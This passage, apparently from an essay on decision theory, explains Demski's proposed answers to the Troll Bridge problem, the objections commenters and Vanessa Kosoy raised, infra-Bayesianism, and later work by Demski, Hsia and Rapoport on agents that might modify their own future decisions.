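Conditional bets work like this, but the usual kind bring back the Troll Bridge problem. Such a bet on "safe, if the agent crosses" combines two simpler bets, one that pays if the agent crosses safely and one that returns the stake if the agent doesn't cross. Once PA proves that crossing leads to an explosion, the first bet is worthless by logic alone, so the price of a safe crossing collapses.

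Demski would instead have traders buy and sell a single contract that they cannot split. It pays if the agent crosses safely and refunds the buyer if the agent stays off the bridge. A trader who believes the proof can bet against a safe crossing, but profits only if the agent crosses and the bridge explodes. If that never happens, the price can stay high. Demski admits that this "sounds like a huge hack".

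It is also a radical change to probability theory, because Demski would give up the ratio P(A and B) / P(B) even where it is defined. Philosophers who have proposed other definitions of conditional probability for cases where P(B) is zero generally keep the ratio everywhere else. The agent would also need the chicken rule again, because a contract that always ends in a refund gives no reliable information about an act that the agent never takes. Demski thinks the Troll Bridge proof would still fail, because an agent that crossed might have done so because the contract's price favored crossing.

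Demski suggests that an artificial agent could also get evidence about untaken acts from a human supervisor, who could look at what the agent expects from those acts and correct the expectations that seem badly wrong. Demski expects such feedback to be sparse, and he doubts that people can assign accurate numerical values to acts.

### Trolls that target the new theory

A troll can punish an agent whose counterfactual and conditional expectations can differ. Suppose the troll blows up the bridge whenever an agent crosses with different counterfactual and conditional values for crossing. If PA proved that crossing leads to −10, the two values would differ, the agent would cross anyway, and the troll would blow up the bridge. The proof would therefore make its own conclusion true, so by Löb's theorem PA does prove that crossing leads to −10. The agent in the proof of concept then crosses and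 gets −10, which is worse than what an evidential agent gets.

Demski foresaw this troll and thinks it is unfair. It punishes everyone who doesn't choose by conditional expectations, and agents who do choose that way already couldn't cross the original bridge. If the troll also keeps punishing the chicken rule, nobody can cross, and staying off is sensible. The constraint on counterfactuals also limits the damage, since the agent learns from a single explosion that crossing would not bring 10.

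A commenter on *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* proposed a troll that is harder to dismiss. It blows up the bridge if X, the system of reasoning the agent uses to work out its counterfactuals, is inconsistent. If X resembles PA closely enough, the original argument also works for X, so the agent concludes in X that crossing would be bad and doesn't cross. The commenter expects any good theory of counterfactuals to include something like logic, because we normally want to draw conclusions about what would happen. If X escapes the argument by giving up some rule of PA, the commenter asks why the agent shouldn't use that weaker logic for everything.

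Demski agrees that this is a serious concern. He answers that X should be extremely weak, so that it lacks what the argument needs. He wants the agent to keep ordinary logic for most of its beliefs and to reduce only logic's influence on its choice of acts. But he concedes that a learning agent could come to trust PA-like reasoning about its acts, and would then be vulnerable again if it started with the wrong beliefs. He aims to define rational agents broadly enough that crossing is *permissible*, and he has no proposal that would make staying off irrational.

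That success is limited, because the same constraint also allows an agent that values crossing at −10 and always stays off the bridge, so it never observes anything that would correct it. Demski hopes that learning would help. If the agent's two values for crossing kept disagreeing, it would have a reason to cross occasionally to find out which was right, as long as it cared enough about the future and didn't fear a trap. But if both values are −10, they don't disagree, and the agent has no such reason to cross. A troll might also count curiosity as a dumb reason for crossing, and then every test would end in an explosion.

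### Should an agent ignore a proof?

An agent that crosses after proving that crossing leads to −10 seems to be crossing for the kind of dumb reason the troll was meant to punish. A commenter raised this with Demski, adding that an agent willing to ignore conclusive evidence at the bridge might ignore it elsewhere.

Demski accepts the first part as an unavoidable drawback of any solution. An agent whose expectations always follow its proofs can't cross, so a solution has to break that connection somewhere. He denies that the agent is ignoring evidence about what would happen. In his view, an agent should learn counterfactuals from experience, and if it has crossed many similar bridges safely, that experience supports the high value it assigns to crossing. He also points out that the agent never sees the proof, because its way of choosing prevents the proof from existing.

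The worry about other situations is harder to answer. Suppose an engineer proves from the strength of a bridge's cables that it will collapse under a truck. A driver should stay off, even if she has never seen a bridge collapse. Demski thinks a logical inductor could often learn that a proof of a bad result makes that result likely, and could make an exception where experience contradicted such proofs. The driver would then trust the engineer because similar proofs had been right about other bridges. It would take a worked-out theory to show that an agent could learn to trust the engineer's proof before its first fatal crossing without also trusting the proof about the troll.

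### Kosoy's infra-Bayesian response

Vanessa Kosoy responded to Demski on behalf of another approach, infra-Bayesianism. According to the podcast AXRP (2021), she and Alex Appel developed it for agents whose real environment may lie outside the possibilities they can consider. It is also meant for environments that can simulate the agent's later actions and reward or punish it for them now, as Newcomb's predictor does. According to the Alignment Forum's entry *Infra-Bayesianism*, it builds on imprecise probability, which allows beliefs that a single exact probability cannot express.

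An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. For example, a hypothesis might be that at least nine in ten crossings are safe, without specifying which ones. In the worst case it allows, crossing is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8 on average. If the hypothesis is true and the agent can learn it, the agent should eventually do at least that well. Kosoy thinks the absence of traps is clearly sufficient for such learning.

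Demski had written that a meaningful solution to Troll Bridge has to involve an agent that respects logic, as the probabilistic agent at the bridge does, and that infra-Bayesian agents don't respect logic. Kosoy asked for a concrete case in which an infra-Bayesian agent would fail for this reason. Demski had none and said he didn't expect one to fail. He found it hard to design an interesting Troll Bridge for an agent that doesn't respect logic.

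He thinks it quite plausible that infra-Bayesian agents and reinforcement learners would handle the bridge, because they eventually discard hypotheses that do badly there. But an observer might learn little from this about how an agent that does reason logically should think about crossing. Kosoy suggested studying the problem with infra-Bayesian modal logic, a version of infra-Bayesianism that can handle statements about proofs, though she did not know what the result would be. She also pointed to work in which an infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a joint belief about observations and actions, in the style of EDT.

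Kosoy also questioned why an agent should care about bets that nobody in its environment can offer. She thinks standards for belief should come from what helps an agent achieve its goals. Demski concedes this weakness, but he values Dutch-book arguments because they lead to principles that are attractive for other reasons. If the Dutch-book argument fails, the main reason to prefer the restrictive theory disappears, and the permissive theory already allows an agent to cross the bridge.

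### Work since 2021

Demski wrote in 2021 that he had "not yet concretely constructed any way out" of the conflict, although he thought the problem of counterfactuals was mostly settled apart from the mathematics. Readers later asked in the comments whether anyone had tried to work out his proposal. One described their own theory, in which counterfactuals agree with conditional beliefs and an agent crosses the bridge and cooperates with a copy of itself. They had not fully formalized it, and it had no account of learning.

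Demski, Hsia and Rapoport later considered a related question, whether an agent would want to modify its own future decisions. In 2021 Demski had suspected that the restrictive theory would do better on this question than the permissive one, because a permissive agent that expected to face Newcomb's problem would have good reason to change itself. The three likewise cite Newcomb's problem as a case in which CDT recommends switching to a different theory.

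However, the agents in their theorems don't have separate counterfactuals. They use updateless decision theory, which evaluates each act from the standpoint of the agent's original beliefs, before it has observed anything. In the simpler version, the agent responds to an observation o with the act a that maximizes

E(u | my policy responds to o with a)

This is conditioning on the act, as in the inferential theory. The theorems avoid trolls by assuming the environment is fair. A fair environment may punish an agent for walking east, but not for being written in C++ or for the details of how it thinks. The troll breaks the spirit of this rule because it allows an agent to cross for one reason and blows it up for crossing for another.

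One of their theorems also assumes, roughly, that the agent expects whatever its future self chooses by maximizing expected utility to be at least as good as any particular choice it could name now. That is a natural assumption for an agent that knows every logical truth, but not for one that is still learning. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens it by letting the agent's confidence in its future choices fall short, as long as the average shortfall shrinks to zero as the agent learns. Demski's restrictive theory needs a similar result for the difference between counterfactual and conditional expectations, and also needs to ensure that a proof about an act is not enough by itself to make the two equal.
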